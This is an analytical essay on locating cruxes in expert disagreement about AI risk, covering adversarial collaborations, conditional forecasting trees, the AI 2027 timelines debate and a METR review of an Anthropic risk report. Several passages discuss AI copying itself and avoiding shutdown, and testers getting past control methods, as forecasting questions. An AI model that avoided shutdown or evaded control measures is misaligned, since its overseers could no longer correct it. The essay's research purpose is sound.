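However, it works badly for someone with several independent reasons for a conclusion. Before counting the downsides of delay, A had no single crux, but might well have named one in a friendly conversation to be helpful. B could then have refuted it and been puzzled when A still supported the slowdown. A swap test would have shown in advance that changing this one assumption would not change A's conclusion.

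There is little evidence that double crux works, and most of it comes from people who teach or use it. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned pairs to double crux or ordinary discussion and then measured which pairs agreed more or judged better. The closest thing to a test is a project in which people who disagreed about AI spent eight weeks looking for cruxes together.

### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

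The Forecasting Research Institute ran this project in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. In the institute's forecasting tournament a year earlier, the median AI expert had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster had put it at 0.38%. Neither group had persuaded the other. Some readers blamed the experts for arguing poorly, and others thought the two groups had spent too little time on each other's arguments.

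Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the second attempt in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the advice of staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project. Participants read, argued on an online forum and met in pairs for video calls, in which they summarised each other's views before looking for cruxes. They debated whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

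| Median | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
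| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups barely converged. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed their change to how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring, shortly after the release of GPT-4. The two sides therefore persuaded each other even less than the small change in the table suggests.

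Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the groups did not understand each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer term, or they had different worldviews.

They found moderate evidence that the two groups had not misunderstood each other. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents mostly matched what the opponents had written. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account left out the concerned group's argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics had argued the opposite, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. These are two ways to write the same chain, and uncertainty pushes the typical result in a different direction in each, as the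 interactive version of Carlsmith's model showed. So the sceptics may have understood most of the arguments without seeing how their opponents had set up the problem.

### Value of information and value of discrimination

To test whether the groups disagreed about the near future, participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all about events that could happen by 2030. They use "crux" loosely, for any question whose answer should change people's beliefs a lot on average. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

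Value of information is how much a person expects to revise a belief once a given question is answered. Write $U$ for the catastrophe and $C$ for the event in the question. The measure relies on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the distance between a new probability $p$ and an old one $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

It is zero if the probability has not changed. The value of information is the average of this distance over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is:

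$$\mathrm{VOI} = P(C)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(U\mid C)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(U\mid \text{not } C)\,\|\,P(U)\big).$$

In an example from the report, Alice thinks that there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her 20% will rise to 28%. Her beliefs are consistent only if it will otherwise fall to 15.7%, because $0.35 \times 28\% + 0.65 \times 15.7\% = 20\%$. With logarithms to base 10,

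$$\mathrm{VOI} = 0.35 \times 0.0080 + 0.65 \times 0.0027 \approx 0.0045.$$

That number is hard to interpret without knowing the maximum. The most informative possible question would settle whether the catastrophe will happen, and it would score 0.217, so Alice's question has about 2% of the maximum value. Reporting this share also makes it easier to compare Alice with a sceptic, who is already nearly certain and has little left to learn.

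Value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people. The report measures the gap $D$ between their probabilities $a$ and $b$ in both directions, as $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b) + \mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,a)$, and subtracts the gap they should expect after learning the answer:

$$\mathrm{VOD} = D_{\text{now}} - \big[P(C)\,D_{C} + P(\text{not } C)\,D_{\text{not } C}\big].$$

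Since the two people may also disagree about $P(C)$, the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds. If the value of discrimination is negative, learning the answer will probably increase their disagreement.

The question that did best for the typical pair was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a controlled environment. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The figures below are for the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom the report calls Blake and Yael.

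| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which makes the compromise 22%. At that probability, the question should close 5.35% of their disagreement. The report converts this to a narrowing of 1.2 points by taking 5.35% of the 22.7-point gap, but averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 1.0 point, or 4.6%. Either way, the best question closes about a twentieth of the gap, mainly because Yael would worry less if METR found nothing. If METR did find these abilities, Blake and Yael would be further apart than before.

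Learning whether control methods were adequate after a slowdown would resolve about 82% of A and B's disagreement about the risk, and learning whether a careless rival led would resolve about 61%. These answers would help because A and B agree about how dangerous each situation would be but disagree about which one will arise. The same answers would do much less to resolve Blake and Yael's disagreement, because those two disagree about what the answers would mean.

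### Why the gap stayed open

The table shows some of the questions, with the median answers of each group.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: how likely | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: how likely | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
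| Major powers officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Enforced international pause in AI research of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 3% | 0.09% |
| US economy grows by at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% |

The groups expected somewhat different things by 2030, but nothing in the table would bring a typical sceptic's estimate close to a typical concerned participant's. This is partly because someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that raises it to 1%. The project may also have missed better questions. Participants did not say how they would react to several surprising events together, which could move a sceptic much further than any one of them.

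The row on a pause may not support A, even though the concerned group's risk falls to 9% if there is one. Participants seem to have answered by imagining what sort of world would agree to a pause, and such a world might be safer for other reasons.

Some of the estimates are also unstable. The project asked twice about the same event, two AI-caused disasters within three years, the second much worse than the first. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe after such disasters at 37%. In a later, in-depth forecast, the median was 17%, which is below the group's starting estimate. Perhaps more thought persuaded people that the disasters would lead governments to act. Anyone using such answers to choose a crux should ask for them again first.

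Of the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most if superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned group would learn most if alignment researchers became less worried. Most sceptics said that the alignment researchers' views would make no difference to them, so learning whether those researchers had changed their minds should widen the typical gap by about 10%. An interviewer could ask an expert whose change of mind would change her own, but it is more useful to then ask what she thinks those people would have discovered.

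Longer-term expectations explain more of the disagreement. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at most kinds of paid thinking by 2100, and they gave similar chances that AI would do very serious harm within 1,000 years. The concerned group placed most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The sceptics thought robots would take much longer than software, companies would adopt new systems slowly, and killing everybody would be difficult. People can investigate these causal claims and forecasts, though few will be settled by 2030.

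Participants even disagreed about whether some developments would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about an extreme economic boom, with world output growing by more than 15% in a year by 2070, ten participants thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no difference. The concerned group was split six to five. Some took the boom as a sign that people can control very capable AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI is close. Two experts who both predict a boom may therefore draw opposite conclusions from it about the risk of catastrophe.

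The evidence on worldviews is harder to judge. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. In the comments on the institute's summary, one reader objected that nobody had checked whether the concerned group reasons like this about other subjects. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, whatever their worldview. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one was weaker for not having persuaded people with excellent forecasting records. This is reasonable, but most of the evidence of their skill comes from questions about the next two years, and it is unclear how far that skill extends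 to 2100.

The project was also small, and Rosenberg and colleagues chose its participants because they disagreed strongly. It shows that two months of careful, paid discussion can leave such people's views almost unchanged. It did at least produce a list of specific differences to replace the explanation that the other side hadn't heard the arguments.

### Conditional trees

Good cruxes are hard to find by brainstorming, so the same institute tried getting them from interviews. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defines a conditional tree as a simplified Bayesian network. Its nodes are possible events, and each branch shows how much an event would change the probability of a final outcome, in this case human extinction caused by AI by 2100.

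They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer asked each person to estimate the risk, then to name events that were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that estimate a lot. The person chose the best event, made it more specific and estimated the risk again, assuming the event had happened. The two of them then repeated these steps for two later dates. Interviewees had a chance to win $1,000 if their interview produced one of the most valuable questions. The interviewers and several colleagues then turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough that someone could later judge whether each event had happened.

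Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction, then rated a selection of these questions. McCaslin and colleagues compared the results with ten popular questions about AI from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

| Question | Average share of maximum value of information |
|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 6.3% |
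| AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting or moving freely by 2030 | 3.6% |
| Income from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% |
| Best question from the websites: OpenAI says by mid-2027 that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence | 0.3% |

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average ($p = 0.025$). Among those due later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance.

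The comparison gives the interviews an advantage. The websites are meant to produce accurate forecasts on popular topics, not to find informative questions. McCaslin and colleagues also chose most of the interview questions because those questions had done well in a quick first round, which involved the same eight superforecasters. Two questions drawn at random from the low-rated ones averaged 0.14%, about the same as the websites' 0.12%. So getting good questions may take both the interviews and the filtering.

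One superforecaster's answer also had a large effect. They thought AI was very unlikely (0.5%) to stop people from voting or using their money, but would multiply their estimate of the risk by 100 if it did, which is the main reason that question scored so high. Without that answer, the advantage for questions due by 2030 would be six or seven times, by a rough calculation from the published averages. That is still considerable for a method that needs only an hour of each expert's time, although the researchers spent much longer writing and rating the 75 questions.

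The method can also show how combinations of events would change forecasters' estimates of the risk, which the adversarial collaboration could not. Seven superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of four events. On average, their estimates would rise to about 11 times their current level if all four events happened and fall to about a third of it if none did. Two of the seven had raised their estimates about fourfold since the main survey, possibly because working through the combinations had changed their minds.

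### When the averages do not fit together

Some of the published averages can't all belong to one consistent person. In *Conditional Trees*, the experts gave an average risk of 17% and an average chance of 37% that AI would stop many people from voting or using their money by 2030. On average, they said this event would multiply the risk by 1.9, to 32%. For these figures to be consistent, the risk must be about 8% if the event doesn't happen, since $0.37 \times 32\% + 0.63 \times 8\% \approx 17\%$. That is about half the original risk, but the largest fall in the diagram of these results, for a different event, is to 0.6 times the original risk.

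The experts may have been consistent. They answered different sets of questions, and McCaslin and colleagues calculated the figures in the diagram by multiplying the whole group's average risk by the average change for each event. Averaging each number separately can produce a mismatch even when each expert's own numbers are consistent.

Medians have the same problem. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's quick forecasts for the METR question were a 40% chance of the finding, and a 20% risk of catastrophe with the finding and 12% without it. These imply an overall risk of 15%, well below the group's final median of 20%. An interviewer running a swap test should therefore take all the numbers from one person, or build a consistent model for the group first.

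### Reading the answers before 2030

Nearly all the short-term questions in the adversarial collaboration run until 2030, as do many of those in *Conditional Trees*. Some can't be answered before then because they depend on a survey or panel that year. Most of the others can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. Almost all the questions settled by, say, 2026 will therefore be "yes", so scoring only those would favor whoever gave the higher probabilities. A fairer check would compare the number of events so far with the number each side expected by that date, but the forecasters would need to state those expectations separately.

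A correct forecast about 2030 may also be weak evidence of who is right about 2100. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving one of several famous problems in mathematics by 2030, and the concerned group gave it 10%. If AI solves one, the sceptics will have made the better forecast, but the median sceptic would hardly change their estimate of the risk, and the median concerned participant would not become more worried.

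## Testing the model and opening it to critics

Swap tests check only the two numbers on which A and B differ. An error in anything their models share would mislead both of them, and comparing the models again would not reveal it.

### Changing one number at a time

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs or structure of a model to see which changes alter its result. The easiest way to start is to change only one number. The table does this for A, who still accepts the delay only if risk falls by at least one percentage point.

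| Input | A's value | A would oppose the slowdown if it were |
|---|---|---|
| Control methods adequate, no slowdown | 50% | above 62% |
| Control methods adequate, slowdown | 70% | below 59% |
| Careless rival leads, no slowdown | 20% | no value |
| Careless rival leads, slowdown | 30% | above 69% |
| Catastrophe: adequate methods, careful leader | 2% | above 27% |
| Catastrophe: adequate methods, careless rival | 6% | above 27% |
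| Catastrophe: inadequate methods, careful leader | 20% | below 8% |
| Catastrophe: inadequate methods, careless rival | 30% | no value |

A's advice is most sensitive to the two estimates about control methods. An error of 11 or 12 points in either one would reverse the advice, but A could be wrong by much more about rivals without reversing it.

But a table like this makes the model look more reliable than it is, because several small errors can add up. Suppose that A is 5 points too optimistic about control methods after a slowdown, 5 points too pessimistic about them without one, and 10 points too low on the chance that a careless rival leads after a slowdown. None of these errors would matter alone, but together they reduce the benefit from 3.3 points to 0.7, and A should change sides.

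### An assumption that both experts share

Experts A and B both put the chance of catastrophe at 6% if control methods are adequate and a careless rival leads. The figure is low because both assume adequate control methods still help when the leader is careless. A swap test can't expose this assumption, because replacing B's 6% with A's 6% changes nothing. They also have no reason to discuss it, since neither has heard the other deny it.

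A careless developer might not use the methods at all, for instance because they make its models slower. In that case, the chance of catastrophe is 30% whenever such a rival leads, however good the methods are. With $m$ for the chance that control methods are adequate and $g$ for the chance that a careless rival leads, the risk becomes

$$P(H) = 0.30\,g + (1-g)\,\big[0.02\,m + 0.20\,(1-m)\big].$$

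| Risk of catastrophe | Methods help with a careless rival | Methods don't help |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown (A and B) | 12.4% | 14.8% |
| Slowdown, A's estimates | 9.1% | 14.2% |
| Slowdown, B's estimates | 14.1% | 22.0% |

The benefit A expects from the slowdown falls from 3.3 percentage points to 0.6, which is too little to justify the delay. A and B would now give the same advice, even though the gap between their estimates has grown from 5 points to nearly 8.

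The main crux also changes from control methods to rivals. Adopting A's view of rivals would now lower B's risk estimate by 6.0 points, while adopting A's view of control methods would lower it by only 1.1. The experts would therefore have been right to argue about rivals in public.

Only one entry in the table of probabilities changed, from 6% to 30%, but the change is structural because one of the arrows in the graph has no effect in some circumstances. An analyst who tested each number by moving it a few points might have tried 10%, found that A's benefit was still 2.8 points, and moved on. To find the problem, she would have had to ask how control methods protect anyone from a developer that doesn't care about them. Other structural changes, such as adding a date or an arrow from the rival to control methods, don't fit in the table.

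An interviewer can look for shared assumptions by marking every number the experts agree on and every arrow they both leave out, then asking each expert separately for a reason. If they give different reasons, or none, their agreement is weak evidence. Showing the graph to someone in neither camp also helps. A security engineer who has watched companies ignore free safety tools would probably object to the 6% immediately.

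### Adding dates to Carlsmith's chain

People who change a model's structure often change its numbers too, and the two effects are easy to confuse. One forum analysis of AI risk starts with a 30% chance that AGI is feasible by some date and an 80% chance that somebody builds it if so, which gives 24%. It then adds a 60% chance of a strong incentive, and assumes people build a feasible AGI 90% of the time with the incentive and 5% of the time without it. The total falls to 17%, and the analysis treats the original 24% as an overestimate. But the new numbers imply that somebody builds a feasible AGI $0.6 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 5\% = 56\%$ of the time, which contradicts the original 80%. The total fell because of this change in the numbers, though it would be useful for an expert who gave both sets of answers to discover the inconsistency.

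Another forum analysis, an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, comes closer to isolating the effect of structure. The writer, who had taught modelling in health economics and was not an AI specialist, thought that people working on AI risk argued far more about Carlsmith's probabilities than about the shape of his model. In Carlsmith's model, a catastrophe requires every premise in a chain to hold. The writer turned this into a race, in which an AI catastrophe happens only if it comes before any unrelated catastrophe, such as a pandemic, and before a solution to alignment so complete that it removes the risk.

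The writer took probabilities and dates from a survey of people interested in AI risk, fixed the probabilities at their averages, and simulated the race thousands of times with dates drawn from the answers. The risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7% because respondents disagreed about dates. The median answers put a catastrophe in 2054–2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, so a model that used only medians would always have alignment solved slightly too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected alignment to be solved first.

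AI's chance of winning a race can only fall when more competitors enter it, so only the size of the fall is informative. There are several reasons to doubt that size. Respondents may already have allowed for the chance of solving alignment in time when they estimated the risk, in which case the model subtracts that chance twice. Part of the fall also represents worlds in which another catastrophe happens first, which is not reassuring. The writer admits that the survey questions were ambiguous and that nobody is likely to solve alignment in a single step.

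The result for delay, which A might want to cite, deserves even more caution. When the writer moved the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070, the risk roughly halved, and each year of delay added about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good future. But the model assumes that alignment gets closer simply because time passes, and the writer acknowledges that money or expertise could be the real constraint. B thinks a year without new models would achieve little, so the model assumes an answer to the main crux between A and B.

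The analysis shows that leaving out dates can change an estimate by about a third, but it gives little reason to prefer 6.7% to 9.8%.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The forecast published with *AI 2027* has had the most thorough public test of any model about AI. It estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the forecast's two methods extends a trend in METR's time horizons. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person an hour.

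The forecasters started with a horizon of 15 minutes that doubled in 4.5 months. They gave roughly equal weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, and what they called superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They also assumed that better AI would speed up AI research, which brought the date forward in both cases.

#### titotal's critique

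In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long analysis of the model and its code (titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*). The main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes $T$ and each later one takes 10% less, then infinitely many doublings take

$$T + 0.9\,T + 0.9^2\,T + \dots = \frac{T}{1 - 0.9} = 10\,T,$$

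which is 45 months when $T$ is 4.5 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, wherever it starts. A Reddit user had tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026. (The median moved to 2035, presumably because exponential growth does depend on where it starts.)

The forecasters had not allowed for any uncertainty about the 10%, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fit about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached infinity and the other reached only a few months. Eleven data points were too few to show which curve was right, so the forecast depended on the forecasters' other reasons for choosing one.

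The second method used RE-Bench, a test of research engineering on which the forecasters put the best human score at about 1.5. They assumed that AI scores would level off at 2.0, and reported that any ceiling from 1.75 to 2.25 gave much the same answer. But every ceiling in that range is above the best human score. With a ceiling of 1.4, AIs would never have reached that score. A sensitivity analysis like this is reassuring only if it includes values that could change the result.

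The code used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, not the fitted curve, and one of them had a much wider range than the fit implied. titotal first accused the forecasters of leaving these dates out of their write-up, then found them in a table and apologised.

Someone who tests a model only by changing the settings it offers can easily miss problems of this kind. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader describes setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. The reader had not noticed how strange the curve was, or several of the other faults titotal found.

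#### The reply and the bug

The forecasters answered in detail in late 2025, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They conceded a mistake that titotal had exposed by running the model backwards. The model implied that AI tools were slowing research down in 2022, which the forecasters did not believe.

The cause was a bug in how the model increased AI's effect on research speed. Lifland put the speed at 1.1 times normal in early 2025 and 8.5 times normal once a superhuman coder exists. He had meant to interpolate between the gains over normal speed, 0.1 and 7.5, which gives a speed of $1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} \approx 1.87$ at the halfway point. The code interpolated between the speeds themselves, which gives $\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5} \approx 3.06$. Fixing this alone made the median date nine months later.

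Titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted corrections to the model, and the forecasters added a few of their own. Together, these changes moved Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500.

They kept the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI far better than any person could complete tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. They also argued that skills such as planning and correcting mistakes matter more in longer tasks and carry over from one long task to another. These are reasonable arguments for some kind of acceleration, but they don't show that it has already begun or that 10% is the right rate. Lifland estimated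 the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his answers implied, and those answers suggested that the curve was too steep at short horizons.

Their answer about the nanosecond test is better. If each doubling is faster than the last, an AI with a much shorter horizon should also be at a much slower stage of growth, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Following the 10% rule back from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds would make that doubling last about 16 years, which would change the forecast enormously. The test changed the starting horizon but not the first doubling time, which depends on it. Any sensitivity analysis that varies one input at a time can have the same problem.

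#### Later versions

The forecasters released a rebuilt model at the end of December 2025. They used it to forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", a milestone reached once a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. They have since revised their forecasts several times.

| Date | Main change | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Rebuilt model | Automated coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
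| April 2026 | Faster doubling of time horizons; Kokotajlo requires a shorter horizon | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Two more ways to extrapolate | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | New estimate of how much AI speeds up research | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows which inputs moved the April forecast. The forecasters adopted METR's revised measurements, added three new models, and then shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new pace. So perhaps a third of his shift of roughly a year and a half came from this judgement, which critics can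 challenge separately from the measurements.

By August, the forecasters shared some of titotal's doubts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and that disagreement about superexponential growth can lead to vastly different predictions. They therefore added one method based on AI companies' revenue and another based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

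Anyone can check a simplified version of the method based on programmers' speed. If AI makes programmers $u$ times as fast today, the gain is $u - 1$. Kokotajlo estimated that this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed of 20, so the time remaining is

$$5 \log_2 \frac{20 - 1}{u - 1} \text{ months}.$$

He estimated $u$ at 2, which leaves 21 months. A survey of Anthropic's staff had given 4, which would leave 13 months, and his own lower bound of 1.04 would leave 44. Disagreement about the current value of $u$ can move the date by about two and a half years.

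Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave similar dates, and took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the methods use much of the same model, and the same people chose the inputs. AI Futures Project admits that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed. Like the agreement between A and B, this agreement could come from a shared mistake.

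The same update revealed that the forecasters had not settled whether their forecasts allowed for a slowdown, such as one caused by government restrictions on AI. Their documents implied that the forecasts did, but the forecasters had not thought much about it, and some had assumed the opposite. The forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Someone using the earlier dates to argue about a slowdown could not have known whether those dates already accounted for one.

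The November update shows how far one new input can move a forecast. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, they had thought that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

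titotal objected that the published evidence did not justify the 2027 forecast. Even if that forecast turns out to be right, the original curve will still have been poorly supported.

### METR's review of a risk report

Critics of a company's risk assessment often can't see the evidence behind it. In May 2026, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had given METR some unpublished material for the review. In the section METR reviewed, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

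METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. It had also found in earlier research that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

The most important objection was that the argument's structure covered only the full automation of research. AI might greatly accelerate AI research before that point, and this could also contribute to a catastrophe. Improving the survey's numbers would not have fixed this omission. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, which would be an example of such acceleration, though by then the company had newer models.

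METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. It agreed because its own tests had since indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. The tests are the stronger reason, since a company that had automated a field might keep it secret. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with the conclusion would not learn that it had rejected the report's argument.

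METR published two versions of its review, an original based on Anthropic's report as METR first received it and another that accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. It recommends reading the original. It also promised a further review if Anthropic's published changes differed from the expected ones in ways that affected its opinion. Keeping both versions is good practice because readers can see what the criticism changed.

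### How a published model can mislead

Decimal places suggest more knowledge than anyone has. A's estimate of a 9.1% risk after a slowdown depends on a guess that control methods have a 70% chance of being adequate. With a guess of 60%, the estimate would be 11.1%, and with 80%, it would be 7.2%. The decimals are useful for checking the arithmetic, but A should tell a policymaker "about 7 to 11%, depending on how much safety researchers achieve".

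A detailed scenario can give the same false impression. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland describes a trade-off between detail and plausibility. Vague claims are more likely to be true, but a specific story gives people something definite to think through. Press coverage tends to focus on the specific part. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the project was built around 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding. It also quotes Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published. Readers who remember only the year will miss that both statements could be true, because the most likely year can come well before the median if the distribution has a long tail of later years.

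Software can also make guesses look more authoritative than they are. Simulating thousands of futures with random values drawn from an expert's guesses adds no evidence about AI, even though a chart of the results looks like data. The *AI 2027* website included a graph of past time horizons with a curve through them. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the forecasting model had not produced the curve, which was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. People had compared new AI models with the curve to judge how accurate the forecast was.

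One remedy is to publish the simplest version that gives roughly the same answer, so readers can work through it by hand. Other people can also simplify a model, as one METR researcher did with the AI Futures Model, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). If the simple and complicated versions give very different dates, critics know the extra parts are responsible and can concentrate on those.

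Publishing a model also exposes someone to more criticism than an opponent who doesn't publish one. If A published a model and B didn't, B could attack A's 70% for years without being asked to defend the belief that a year of research achieves very little. The *AI 2027* forecasters made a similar complaint. Like Epstein, they argued that people who refuse to give numbers still rely on assumptions about the future. titotal had written a scenario in response to their contest, but specifically said it was not a forecast.

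Critics can be right about a bug without having a rival model, so it would be foolish to ignore them until they build one. But once the discussion moves from whether A's model works to what developers should do, B's view needs as much scrutiny as A's. The interviewer can give B a copy of A's graph without the numbers and ask B to add numbers or change the arrows.

People who publish a model can also escape criticism if their real reasons aren't in it. One commenter on the *AI 2027* dispute doubted that the curve-fitting much influenced the forecasters' beliefs, and thought it served more as a check. When AI Futures Project explained why Kokotajlo expects an automated coder sooner than Lifland, it listed several inputs and then a "pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents is heading, which no one can check for errors by reading the code.

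Forecasters can at least show how large this unwritten part is by publishing the model's result and their own adjustment separately. In the August update, Halstead reported that the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and that he had lowered it to 60%, mainly because the model seemed overconfident. Critics can then ask what justifies the ten-point adjustment.

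## Deciding while the models still differ

Suppose an official has to advise her government this month on whether to back the slowdown. She has A's and B's models, which have both passed every test so far but still lead to opposite recommendations. She could follow the expert she trusts more, but she may also be able to change the plan so that less depends on which expert is right.

### Assumption-based planning

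RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for this in work for the US Army. Dewar (1993), in *Assumption-based planning*, presents it as a planning tool for "very uncertain times". Planners normally use it on a plan they have already made. According to RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), unwelcome surprises often come from an assumption that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making. The method has five steps:

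1. List the assumptions. For each part of the plan, ask what has to be true for it to work.
2. Find the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change a lot without it. It is vulnerable if something that could plausibly happen during the life of the plan would make it fail.
3. Choose signposts. A signpost is an observable event agreed in advance as a sign that an assumption is failing.
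4. Choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which limit the damage if it fails anyway.

The second step shortens the list considerably. A slowdown depends on frontier training needing huge numbers of chips, since otherwise nobody could monitor it, but this is unlikely to change within a year. The heads of the leading companies could easily change within a year, but a well-written agreement would survive that. The official can leave both off the list. Two assumptions from the A and B graph stay on it:

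| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A less careful rival will not take the lead | An outside rival matches the leaders' best model on tests chosen beforehand | Slow down only if rivals do too, and inspectors can verify it | Keep chips and staff ready to resume training |
| Safety researchers will use the year well | After six months, outside testers still get past the best control methods easily | Let researchers study the newest models | Restrict what the newest models may do until the methods improve |

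The signpost for safety research has to be about test results. B already expects "some good papers", so many publications in a year would not help decide between A and B.

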